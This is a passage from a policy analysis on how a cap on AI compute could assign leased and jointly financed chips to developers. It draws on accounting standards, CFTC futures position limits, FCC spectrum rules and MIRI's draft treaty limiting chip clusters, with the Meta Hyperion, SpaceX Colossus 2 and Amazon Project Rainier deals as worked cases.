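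Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana through a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Fortune (2025) puts the cost at $27 billion and reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the venture's bonds. According to Verdict, Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a one-time payment of $3 billion from the venture.

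Meta will lease the whole campus once construction is complete, for an initial four years with options to extend. Leases for sites of this size typically run for at least 10 years, according to Bisnow. To reassure the investors, Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe the venture $5 billion, or less if the guarantee were capped at a lower amount.

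The venture probably won't own the chips. Hyperion is due to start with 2 gigawatts of computing, so $27 billion comes to $13.5 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana costs about $38 billion per gigawatt. The difference suggests that the venture is paying for buildings, power and cooling, and that Meta will buy the chips itself. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 2 gigawatts would support about 2.4 million H100e. An ownership test would count all of them against Meta, although Meta owns only a fifth of the buildings.

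At SpaceX's Colossus 2, the developer has the land and investors bought chips. Press reports in October 2025 described an SPV of about $20 billion that would lease Nvidia chips to xAI, with $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt (TechInformed). Nvidia would provide up to $2 billion of the equity. The full $2 billion would be 27% of the equity, enough to count the chips against Nvidia under a 25% financial-interest test. LongPort reported that the SPV could lease or sell the chips to others if xAI no longer needed them, while IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* called the deal lease-to-own.

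SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and its listing filing, the *S-1/A*, gives firmer figures. It describes three equipment leases with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, with total payments of $6.99 billion, $6.63 billion and $6.59 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the rent. An xAI subsidiary signed the leases in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

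tED Magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* describes one of the purchases. A Valor fund bought $5.4 billion of equipment, including GB200 chips, with $3.5 billion from Apollo. It leased the equipment to the xAI subsidiary under a triple net lease, in which the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. The price closely matches the $5.365 billion of debt that SpaceX recorded for the January lease. At the price Indosat paid for its GB200 systems in Indonesia, $5.4 billion would buy about 124,000 chips, or roughly 310,000 H100e.

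Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, needs no special-purpose vehicle. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the user. OODA Loop reports that Amazon built the campus exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models. At the end of 2025, the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100 equivalents. By October 2026, it had grown to an estimated 818,000 H100 equivalents, more than half of a cap of 1.5 million.

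### When a contract contains a lease

Under the US accounting standard, ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives a customer control of an identified asset for a period of time in return for payment. To have control, the customer must be entitled to substantially all the economic benefit of using the asset and be able to direct its use, which usually means deciding how and for what purpose it is used. The international standard, IFRS 16, defines a lease in almost the same way.

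If the provider has only one data center that could do the job, that data center is the identified asset even if the contract doesn't name it. A physically separate part, such as one hall or one rack, also qualifies. A share of a pool's capacity qualifies only if it is nearly the whole pool.

The provider may also have a right to substitute other machines. If that right is substantive, the contract has no identified asset and so is not a lease. The right is substantive only if the provider can in practice switch machines throughout the contract and would gain from doing so; a right only to replace broken chips does not count.

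Meta easily passes this test for Hyperion's buildings because it will lease the entire campus and decide what runs there. If Meta buys the chips, it will own them and not need to lease them.

SpaceX kept the chips from the first two Valor deals on its balance sheet and recorded the investors' money as a loan. US accounting rules do not recognize a sale if the seller leases the asset back on terms that leave it with most of what an owner would have. SpaceX says this is why the first deal was a "failed" sale and leaseback. As of March 31, 2026, the company owed about $9.0 billion under the two deals.

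An ownership test based on legal title would count the same chips against Valor's fund. If each of the three leases covers about 310,000 H100e, the test would remove more than 900,000 H100e from SpaceX's total, about two-thirds of what it had near Memphis in mid-2026. A regulator could prevent this by counting chips against any company that carries them on its balance sheet, whoever holds title.

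However, the company that reports chips on its balance sheet may not be the one using them. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX leases roughly 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic and roughly 110,000 to Google. If some of those GPUs come from the Valor leases, Valor's fund owns them, SpaceX reports them as property, and Anthropic or Google runs workloads on them.

Project Rainier is harder to classify without the contract. PPC Land describes it as part of Amazon's EC2 cloud service, through which customers rent virtual computers. A virtual computer can run on any suitable machine, which suggests an ordinary cloud service. But Amazon had deployed only about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and half that many were already at New Carlisle at the end of 2025. Amazon could hardly have moved Anthropic's work to other Trainium2 chips without displacing most of the other customers using them. Any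 right Amazon had to substitute machines was therefore probably not substantive.

Anthropic also chooses the workloads, so a contract that reserves the campus for Anthropic probably contains a lease. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user, but even a sole user is not entitled to substantially all of the chips' benefit if Amazon may give them to other customers whenever it wants.

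The result is different for an ordinary cloud contract. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100e from a pool of 400,000, and the provider can move the work to any machines in the pool. There is no identified asset, so the developer has bought a service and records only its bills. If it signed 75 such contracts with different providers, it could use 1.5 million H100e without leasing any chips.

### When an SPV belongs to its tenant

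The US consolidation standard, ASC 810, has special rules for companies whose shareholders lack real control or have too little money at risk, which includes many SPVs. A party must include such an SPV in its own accounts, regardless of the percentage of shares it owns, if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the SPV's financial results and exposure to losses or benefits that could be significant to the SPV.

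The international standard, IFRS 10, applies a similar test to every kind of company. To meet it, an investor must have power over the company, exposure to returns that vary with the company's performance, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns.

At Hyperion, Meta has a 20% stake and has guaranteed to make up part of any fall in the campus's value, so it could bear significant losses. It is less clear whether Meta has power over the activities that matter most to the venture's results. If those are building and running the campus, Meta has a strong claim, because it operates the site. If they are mainly finding a new tenant or selling the campus after Meta leaves, Blue Owl may have the power. The short lease helps Meta's case for leaving the venture out of its accounts, because it makes an early departure possible, but the guarantee weakens that case.

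Meta describes its agreements with the venture as operating leases. This suggests that it does not consolidate the venture, because companies cancel out leases within a group when they combine their accounts.

SpaceX probably does not have to consolidate Valor's fund for the Colossus 2 chips, because Valor manages the fund and the fund's investors lose money if the chips are worth less than expected when the leases end. SpaceX's guarantee covers its own subsidiary's rent. Gracias's seat on SpaceX's board closely connects the two companies, but does not by itself give SpaceX power over the fund.

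The table shows which company each test would probably hold responsible for the chips:

| Arrangement | Legal title | Lease accounting | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Meta, if it buys the chips | no lease of chips; Meta leases the buildings | Meta, as owner of the chips |
| Colossus 2 chips bought by Valor | Valor's fund | SpaceX | probably not SpaceX |
| Project Rainier | Amazon | Anthropic, if it has an exclusive right | Amazon; there is no SPV |
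| Pooled cloud contract | the provider | the provider | the provider |

Consolidation is therefore a poor main test for leased compute. The right to sell the chips in five years may decide who consolidates an SPV, but it has little to do with who can train models on them today. Consolidation would be more useful for chips that no one is leasing. If SpaceX returned its chips to Valor's fund and they sat idle, the regulator could count them against whoever controlled the fund.

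It would also help where the developer controls an SPV but has no lease with it. For example, the SPV might run the chips itself and sell finished experiments to the developer. That may not be a lease, because the SPV decides what runs, but the developer can direct the SPV.

### Contract terms that change the answer

Lease accounting depends on details that make little difference to how much compute a developer can use. Suppose a developer rents 500,000 of a data center's 600,000 H100e, or 83%, under a contract that doesn't name any racks. Accountants often treat about 90% as "substantially all" of the capacity, so this contract would probably be a service rather than a lease. If the provider moved 50,000 of its spare H100e to another site, the developer's share would rise to 91%, and the same contract could become a lease.

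The developer could also turn a lease into a service by giving up its right to particular machines. A cloud company with plenty of spare chips could promise the same total capacity while keeping a genuine right to swap the chips that provide it. The developer would lose very little, because software can usually hide which chips run its jobs. This promise becomes easier to keep as clouds grow, so lease accounting would cover less of the capacity at the largest providers.

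A substitution clause in a contract would not by itself make the right substantive. Under ASC 842, a customer that cannot readily tell whether a substitution right is substantive must presume that it is not. But each contract requires a judgment about the provider's spare capacity and costs, and that judgment could determine whether several hundred thousand chips count toward the cap.

A company consolidates an SPV only if it meets both conditions, so a developer could also avoid consolidation by failing just one. It could let an independent manager decide whether to sell or re-lease the site, which would weaken the case that the developer has power over the SPV. Or it could pay an insurer to take on the risk that the chips lose value. Either change could keep the SPV out of the developer's accounts even if the developer still used every chip.

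A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by dropping the requirement for an identified asset. If a contract guarantees a developer 500,000 H100e and lets it choose the workloads, all 500,000 would count against the developer, whichever machines supply them. The regulator could still ask who directs the use, as accounting rules do, since companies and auditors know how to answer that. Capacity that the provider may withdraw at any moment would need a different measure, such as average use over a month.

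Auditors' records would still help the regulator check a developer's declarations. They include signed contracts, start dates and guarantees, which a developer would find difficult to hide. But accounts measure leases in dollars, and a $6.6 billion lease could cover very different numbers of H100e depending on the chip and the year. The regulator would also need an inventory of the chips under each contract.

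### Short leases and renewal options

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how a very large rental can be short in accounting terms. At $1.25 billion a month, it is worth about $45 billion over the three years to May 2029. But SpaceX says either party can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is firmly committed at any time. MetaTrader's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* quotes Elon Musk describing the deal as "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter". By his description, the first firm period would last six to nine months.

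Under US accounting rules, a lease term generally covers only the period in which the parties can enforce the lease. Once both can leave without a significant penalty, the remaining years do not count toward the term. Companies may keep leases of 12 months or less off their balance sheets, and international rules have a similar exemption. If Anthropic's contract is a lease at all, the company might therefore record no asset for about 325,000 GPUs.

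If a cap limits the capacity a company holds at one time, the length of a lease should not matter. The GPUs Anthropic leases from SpaceX would count toward Anthropic's total from the day it could use them until the day it lost access. If SpaceX took them back for its own models, they would count toward SpaceX's total instead, so SpaceX would need enough room under its cap before giving notice.

A strict daily count could put a developer over the cap while it changes providers. Suppose Anthropic used 1.4 million H100e and wanted to replace 300,000 of them with equal capacity from another provider. If it ran both sets for a month during the move, its total would rise to 1.7 million. The regulator could allow a brief overlap if the developer had already given notice on the old lease, but it would have to refuse repeated extensions.

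Renewal options affect how quickly a company can adjust if the regulator lowers the cap. Accountants count an option period as part of a lease only if the customer is reasonably certain to renew. Meta may be able to leave Hyperion after four years, but leaving could trigger a payment under the guarantee. The regulator should not count the option years as extra capacity, since they cover the same chips, but it would need to know about them to judge what a lower cap would cost Meta.

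### Capacity that a developer has ordered but not received

A signed lease goes on the customer's balance sheet only when the provider makes the asset available. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had signed operating leases worth $1.6 billion, with an average term of 7.2 years, that had not yet begun, so it disclosed them in a note instead. The total includes an arrangement with its power supplier Stateline, so it cannot be converted into a number of chips.

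New Carlisle shows how much difference the starting date could make. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements:

| Date | Buildings in operation | Capacity in H100e | Share of a 1.5 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 300,000 | 20% |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 471,000 | 31% |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 686,000 | 46% |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 818,000 | 55% |
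| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,746,000 | 116% |

If Anthropic has already contracted for the whole campus, counting capacity from the signing date would put it over the cap now, although more than half of the chips are not there yet. Anthropic would have to give up chips elsewhere more than a year before it could use their replacements. The rule would also discourage long contracts, which providers use to raise money for construction.

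Counting only from delivery avoids this, but the regulator might not learn of the excess until 14 new buildings were ready to open. By then Amazon and its suppliers would have spent tens of billions of dollars, and the regulator would face heavy pressure to grant an exception. Outside observers could not tell it exactly when the buildings would open. Epoch AI dates the opening of buildings 17 and 18 partly from a rule of thumb that buildings begin operating about five months after workers finish the roof.

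A better rule would count chips from the day the developer can use them but require it to report signed contracts, options and delivery dates in advance. If scheduled deliveries would put it over the cap, the developer would have to say which other capacity it would give up. The regulator could require this plan before most of the construction spending. Deals still under negotiation would not count. In October 2026, for instance, Bloomberg reported on a proposed $40 billion financing of Nvidia chips for SpaceX, but EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026) found no announcement of it in the company's quarterly filing.

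Existing contracts would make switching to such a rule expensive. If a new cap kept Anthropic from using New Carlisle's full capacity, the company could still owe Amazon the full $110 billion it has committed to spend. The government could phase in the cap as contracts expire, or let developers transfer capacity to companies with room under their own caps. Transfers would reduce total use sooner than a phase-in only if the companies receiving the capacity left some of the chips idle.

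## Existing caps on commodity positions and radio spectrum

US regulators have long limited each company's holdings of commodity futures and radio spectrum. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits speculative positions in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity later at a price fixed now. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews how much radio spectrum a mobile phone company holds in each county. Both agencies have had to decide whose total should include an asset when its owner, manager and investors are different companies.

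### Adding up commodity positions

A trader with enough contracts can distort a commodity's price, especially in the "spot month", when the contracts are about to expire. The CFTC therefore limits spot-month positions in 25 futures contracts and others closely tied to them. In natural gas, a trader may hold at most 2,000 contracts that end in physical delivery. Companies can get exemptions for hedging, for example when a gas producer sells futures to protect itself against a fall in price.

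Under the attribution rule, 17 C.F.R. § 150.4, a company must add an account's positions to its own if it controls the account's trading or owns at least 10% of the account or of the entity that holds it. The company must count all of the account's positions, even if its stake is only 10%. Traders who act together under an express or implied agreement must also combine their positions.

The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) gives the agency's reasons. The agency had generally found that an investor with a stake of less than 10% neither controls the trading nor can use such stakes to build up a large position across many accounts. It kept an ownership threshold because judging control separately for every trader would be a heavy administrative burden, and because owners might influence trading in ways the agency could not prove.

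### The exemption for independent trading

An owner can leave a company's positions out of its own total if the two trade independently. In 2013 the CFTC proposed to let owners of up to 50% do this by filing a notice, while majority owners would have needed its approval. Many companies objected, and the final rule lets even a 100% owner do it by filing a notice. The CFTC reasoned that an owner can cause unwarranted price changes only if it controls the trading.

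FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a slide deck from the futures industry's trade association, sets out five conditions. The owner and the company it owns must:

- have no knowledge of each other's trading decisions
- trade through separately developed, independent systems
- enforce written procedures that keep each from seeing the other's trades, including separate physical locations
- share no employees who control trading decisions
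- have no risk management systems that reveal trades or strategies to the people who control the other's trading

The CFTC interprets some of these conditions generously. Locked doors with restricted access are generally enough to make two locations separate, but giving traders their own desks is not enough. The companies may share lawyers, accountants and directors who take no part in trading decisions.

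Critics thought the exemption was too generous. Senator Carl Levin wanted to deny it to anyone who owned more than 25%, and to have the CFTC review the facts before any exemption took effect. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy warned that owners could get around the limits by creating more subsidiaries. Better Markets, an advocacy group, cited research that found internal barriers in financial conglomerates often fail to stop information from spreading. The CFTC replied that companies meeting the conditions would be little more able to coordinate than two unrelated traders.

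Suppose a parent owns 60% of Fund A, which has 1,400 contracts to buy natural gas, and 15% of Fund B, which has 900. The parent has no contracts itself. (Passive investors in pooled funds have a separate exemption, which this example leaves aside.)

| Treatment | Parent's total | Position against the 2,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 2,300 | 300 over |
| Exemption for Fund B | 1,400 | within |
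| Exemptions for both funds | 0 | within |
| Pro rata attribution, which the CFTC does not use | 975 | within |

Without an exemption, the group has to give up 300 contracts even though each fund alone is within the limit. Contracts to sell are subtracted from contracts to buy, so if Fund B's 900 contracts were to sell gas, the parent's total would be 500. With exemptions, each fund has its own limit, so a parent with ten independent subsidiaries could own companies holding up to 20,000 contracts in total.

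### How the position limits have worked

The CFTC has never fully applied the exemption's filing requirement. In August 2017, six months after the rule took effect, the CFTC's staff said they would not recommend action against owners who failed to file notices in advance. Owners have to file only if asked, and then within five business days. After three trade groups asked for another extension (FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG, 2025), the staff extended the relief until a future rule on the subject takes effect (Ropes & Gray, *Welcome Relief*, 2025). The relief also drops a requirement to combine accounts with substantially identical strategies, unless the trader is willfully evading the limits.

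As a result, traders currently submit none of the notices, according to the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), which calls its paperwork estimates "hypothetical". The agency therefore has no standing list of owners that claim to be independent of their subsidiaries. The exchanges collect some of this information. ICE, for example, asks applicants for their written procedures, an organization chart and a list of accounts. Knowingly lying to an exchange in such an application is a felony.

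Exceeding a position limit is an offense whatever the trader intended. In September 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity marketer $1.5 million for exceeding a 2,000-contract limit on ICE, and the exchange fined the company another $1 million. The CFTC fined a second trader $800,000 the same day. ICE also fined a trader $450,000 that month and made it give up $5 million. In each case, the trader relied on an exemption but did not keep to its terms. A compute cap that exempts some uses could face the same problem.

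None of the cases FIA describes appears to involve a parent hiding a subsidiary's positions. That could mean that the attribution rule works or that such evasion is hard to detect.

Another gap in the limits is that a trader can hold 2,000 cash-settled natural gas contracts on each of three exchanges and another 2,000 through private deals, for a total of 8,000. A compute cap would have the same weakness if it gave a developer a separate allowance at each cloud provider.

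Private contracts called swaps are the closest equivalent to private cloud leases. A swap counts toward the limits only if its material terms are identical to those of a listed contract. Companies and CFTC staff disagree about whether a swap that settles in cash can match a future that ends in physical delivery. FIA and another trade group asked the CFTC to decide in December 2022, but as of March 2026 it had not, so companies were choosing their own interpretation. In its slides, FIA also asks how the agency monitors compliance with the limits on swaps at all. A narrow definition of rented compute could lead to similar disputes, and developers could adjust their contracts to fall outside it.

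Extending the limits also took a decade. The CFTC adopted a broader set in 2011, but a federal court struck it down in 2012 after a derivatives trade group sued. The agency finished a replacement in 2021. Britain is narrowing its limits. Its new rules, due to take effect in July 2026, cover 14 critical contracts and related ones instead of all commodity derivatives.

### Who holds a block of spectrum

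Mobile phone companies need government licenses to transmit on most of the frequencies they use. Regulators measure spectrum in megahertz (MHz), the width of the frequency range. The FCC's *Rules governing mobile spectrum holdings*, at 47 C.F.R. § 20.22, attribute a company's spectrum to anyone who holds a majority of its votes, is a general partner in it or controls it in practice, including through the power to block decisions. A stake of 10% or more counts even without control.

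The FCC calculates an indirect stake by multiplying the percentages along the chain of ownership, treating any link above 50% as 100%. If A owns 20% of B and B owns 40% of C, A's interest in C is 8% and does not count. If B instead owns 51% of C, A's interest is 20% and does count. A parent therefore cannot shrink its share by adding levels of 51% ownership, as it could if the FCC multiplied the actual percentages.

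The FCC also attributes spectrum to a manager who can determine or significantly influence a company's services or prices. A similar clause for compute could cover a developer that runs data centers by contract while owning only minority stakes in them. The FCC attributes a company's spectrum to its officers and directors too, which goes further than a compute cap would need. Under an equivalent rule, all of SpaceX's compute would count toward each director's personal total.

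Convertible debt generally does not count until the lender exchanges it for voting shares. Under the same rule, Amazon's convertible notes would not count toward its stake in Anthropic.

### Leases that count twice

The FCC counts long-term leases of spectrum for commercial use against both the license holder and the renter. The same applies to subleases. The only exception was for renters trying to qualify for reserved licenses in one past auction.

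The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) describes a type of lease in which the license holder keeps legal control of the spectrum but gives the renter practical control. Under the FCC's *Spectrum Leasing* rules, such a lease is long-term if its term, or a series of combined terms, is longer than a year. A company therefore cannot avoid attribution by repeatedly renewing a six-month lease.

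Consider a county where the FCC takes a closer look at any company with 385 MHz or more. Alpha holds licenses for 300 MHz, rents 50 MHz from Beta for five years and owns 12% of Gamma:

| Company | Own licenses | Rented from Beta | Through stake in Gamma | Total in MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 300 | 50 | 60 | 410 |
| Beta | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Gamma | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Alpha is 25 MHz over the trigger. The three totals add up to 670 MHz, although the companies have licenses for only 560 MHz. Beta's total stays at 200 MHz whether or not it leases anything out. If the lease lasted only a year, Alpha's total would fall to 360 MHz. Alpha would also fall below the trigger if it sold a quarter of its Gamma shares, because its stake would drop to 9%.

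### From a hard cap to a review

The FCC once barred any company from holding more than 45 MHz of certain mobile spectrum in an area, or 55 MHz in rural areas, according to its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review*. The agency ended this cap in 2003 and began judging deals one by one. In 2012, in *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings*, it asked whether to bring back fixed limits, but in 2014 it kept case-by-case review for deals between companies.

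The FCC now uses a "spectrum screen" to choose which deals to examine more closely. The screen applies when a buyer would hold about a third or more of the suitable spectrum in a county, or 385 of 1,123 MHz in most of the country. Purchases of frequencies below 1 GHz get a stricter review if the buyer would hold at least 68 of the 204 MHz available in that range.

AT&T's purchase of spectrum from EchoStar shows how little the screen restricts companies. The deal gave AT&T up to 405 MHz and put it above the main trigger in ten local markets with less than 1% of the US population. AT&T exceeded the trigger for low frequencies in 354 markets with about 65% of the population. The FCC approved the deal in May 2026, noting that its screens "are not a hard cap".

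The FCC pointed to competition from T-Mobile and Verizon, which also had substantial spectrum in these markets, and to EchoStar's small share of mobile connections, only 1.2% nationwide. The Rural Wireless Association objected that spectrum was becoming concentrated in the three national companies. Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute made a similar objection and regretted the loss of a possible fourth national network, though they preferred that the spectrum go to AT&T rather than to its two larger rivals. The FCC answered that it judges each deal by the markets involved, and that the critics had shown no specific harm from AT&T's holdings.

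In December 2025 the FCC also waived a hard limit for AT&T's purchase of licenses from the former UScellular. The temporary limit barred any one company from holding more than 40 MHz in the 3.45 GHz band. It had expired by the time of the EchoStar decision, which let AT&T hold up to 100 MHz, the whole band, in some places.

Companies can also stay below the screen by trading licenses. When T-Mobile exchanged spectrum with the investment firm Grain in 2026, the FCC found that neither company reached either trigger.

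### Records of futures, spectrum and chips

Both regimes depend on records that don't exist for AI compute. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of every futures contract, so each contract appears in its books. Clearing members and brokers send the CFTC daily reports on large positions and identify the people behind the accounts. The CFTC can then add up a trader's positions across brokers without relying on the trader's figures.

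Spectrum licenses record who holds each frequency, and anyone can look up the holders in a public database. Selling a license requires the FCC's consent, and companies report leases on FCC Form 608. Transmitting without a license is illegal, and other users of the same frequency may notice the interference.

| | Futures | Mobile spectrum | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | clearing house and broker accounts | public licenses | invoices and private contracts |
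| Regulator sees changes | daily | when companies file a sale or lease | mostly through company disclosures |
| Unit | contracts of a standard size | MHz in a county | depends on the chip and the speed measured |
| Rented holdings | no direct equivalent | count against both sides if long-term | no rule |

A buyer can use AI chips without telling any authority, except where export rules require it. A registry of rented compute would provide part of the missing record, but companies would have less reason to use it than phone companies have to file their licenses. A compute law could make unregistered leases unenforceable. Lenders that finance data centers would then probably insist on registration, because they depend on the rent.

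The amount of usable spectrum in a county changes slowly, so a limit of one-third allows a company roughly the same amount from year to year. The supply of AI compute, by contrast, grows with every new shipment of chips, and a one-third limit would grow with it. At the end of 2025, when the world had roughly 20 million H100e, that limit would have allowed each company about 6.7 million, more than even Google owned. Such a rule could keep one company from dominating AI but would not slow the whole industry.

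### What a compute cap could borrow

The CFTC's 10% rule gives a regulator a practical starting point because the owner has to show that it is independent. Under a compute cap, the burden would be on Amazon and Google to show that they do not direct Anthropic's use of chips. The condition on shared knowledge would need to change because Amazon supplies many of Anthropic's chips and so necessarily knows something about Anthropic's plans. Commodity traders faced a similar problem and asked the CFTC to confirm that they would not lose the exemption because of what they learned as parties to a trade.

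Adding holdings together can also lead companies to share information that regulators would prefer they keep separate. The CFTC recognized that corporate groups might have to monitor and coordinate their subsidiaries' trading to stay within a shared limit. If Anthropic's chips counted toward both Amazon's and Google's totals, each investor would need current figures on the chips of a company it competes with. The regulator could avoid this by calculating the totals itself.

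The exemption for wholly owned companies is much less suitable for AI. Suppose Google divided its research among three labs that shared no staff, code or results, and each lab got a cap of 1.5 million H100e, or 4.5 million in total. A year later, Google could combine the labs' best discoveries in one model. To prevent this, the barriers between labs would have to last as long as the research was useful, whereas traders only need to be kept separate while their positions are open.

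Counting a lease against both sides would let SpaceX take back the chips it rents to Anthropic without going over its cap, because its total would already include them. Counting leases twice does little harm to phone companies, since going over the spectrum screen only leads to a review. Under a hard cap, however, cloud companies might have to stop buying chips for their customers. A regulator could set a higher limit for chips that a company owns and rents out than for chips it uses.

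The FCC's reasoning would be a poor model for deciding whether to let a company exceed a compute cap. The FCC saw the EchoStar deal as less harmful to competition because AT&T's rivals had large spectrum holdings. If the aim is to slow AI research, rivals' large holdings of compute are a reason to be stricter. Case-by-case review might also be too slow, as with Britain's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. AT&T announced the EchoStar deal in August 2025 and waited about nine months for approval.

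A compute cap could copy the strict liability of the futures limits, but the fines would have to be far larger. At typical rental prices, $1.5 million would rent 600,000 H100s for 50 to 100 minutes. ICE also made a company give up $5 million in profits. That approach would scale better with the size of the violation, but the regulator would have to work out how much of a developer's profit came from the chips above the cap.

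## A draft treaty that limits chip clusters instead of owners

Futures and spectrum regulators add up what each company holds. A treaty could instead limit how many AI chips may operate together without supervision, whoever owns them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries to prevent this.

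An earlier version accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gave more of the work to a single international agency. The November 2025 draft leaves much of the checking to the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate it. Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference version keeps the same limits on clusters and training.

### What counts as a cluster

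The draft regulates any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100e:

16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers
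- they are networked to perform workloads together

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The US remote access rule, which adds up "linked data centers", applies only from a capacity 47 times as large. Five of Nvidia's newer GB300s exceed the limit, at about 60,000 TPP each, and a single rack of 72 GB200s exceeds it tenfold.

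The phrase "any set of AI chips" needs to be more precise because, read literally, it could include unconnected chips, even all the chips in the world. The notes to the draft refer to interconnected chips, so the three conditions presumably apply to every cluster.

### Consolidation and monitoring

Each country would have 120 days to find all covered clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, and their owners would still own the chips. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely, much as a cloud customer does. If the US government took the chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

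Countries would also send the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips in these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

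Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared workloads to see whether the results match. If the inspectors could not rule out prohibited uses, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft pairs these checks with limits on individual training runs. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. The cluster limit supports these thresholds by making large runs on unmonitored chips slow. At 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

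### Owners, tenants and investors

The four attribution tests produced different results for the 100,000 H100s owned by a special-purpose vehicle. Under the draft, these chips are a covered cluster in a declared facility. The register does not require the owner, tenant or investor to be listed, and the training limits stay the same if any of them changes.

The draft can leave these questions open because it doesn't limit how many monitored chips a company may hold. OpenAI could double its number of chips to serve customers with existing models, as long as inspectors could verify the use. The closest the draft comes to a cap on holdings is letting the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the world's annual production of AI chips. Such a limit would restrain the total supply without dividing it among companies.

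The cluster and training limits would also do little to restrict small experiments. Training runs below 10^22 operations need no approval, and 100,000 H100s can complete a run of about that size roughly every 100 seconds. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A government that wanted to slow research by limiting chips would need more than the cluster rule, because that rule would leave most of a developer's experiments unrestricted.

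The use of existing models has become harder to monitor since MIRI wrote the draft. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for running them to advance superintelligence much, and warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. AI agents now do part of AI research, so inspectors would have to tell whether a model is answering customers or doing restricted research on the same chips.

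A tenant's identity could matter again for countries outside the agreement. The draft lets these countries rent monitored chips, but its notes suggest that the coalition could forbid this if necessary. Cloud companies would then have to find out who was behind each customer, as they do under the US remote access rule.

### Where one cluster ends

For smaller sites, regulators would need to decide which chips belong together. These cases apply the draft's three conditions:

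| Chips | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers with eight H100s each in one building | yes | 24 H100e in one place |
| Ten unrelated tenants with eight H100s each in one building | yes | 80 H100e in one place |
| Two sites with 10 H100e each and a 40-gigabit connection | yes | bandwidth |
| 100 sites with 15 H100e each, training one model over slow connections | yes | joint workload |
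| 100 sites with 15 H100e each, running unconnected experiments | apparently not | no site exceeds the limit |

Ignoring ownership has a drawback in the case of the ten tenants. None has more than eight H100s, but together their chips form a covered cluster because they are in the same building. The site would have to be a declared facility, and inspectors would monitor all ten tenants. If each tenant kept its server in its own office, none would be covered.

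The last row shows the opposite problem, with one owner holding 1,500 H100e, more than 90 times the limit, without any covered cluster. The draft forbids breaking up an existing cluster to escape the rules and moving smaller groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. It does not clearly forbid an owner from buying chips for 100 separate sites from the start, although governments must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters.

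An inspector who suspected deliberate splitting would first have to show that the 100 sites had a common owner. If each site belonged to a different company, this would require the same affiliate rules and ownership records as a cap on holdings. The inspector might also be able to show that the experiments formed one project, because the draft counts large automated searches for the best training settings as training runs.

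A company would struggle to hide a fleet the size of a leading developer's by splitting it among small sites. At 15 H100e per site, it would need 100,000 sites to hold 1.5 million H100e, the cap used as an example in earlier sections. But the draft's training limits are far below what such a fleet can do, so a company could still violate them with a much smaller hidden fleet.

### Training over slow connections

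The limit on clusters is most useful if large training runs need many chips in one place. Newer methods let separate sites train longer on their own before exchanging compressed updates over the internet.

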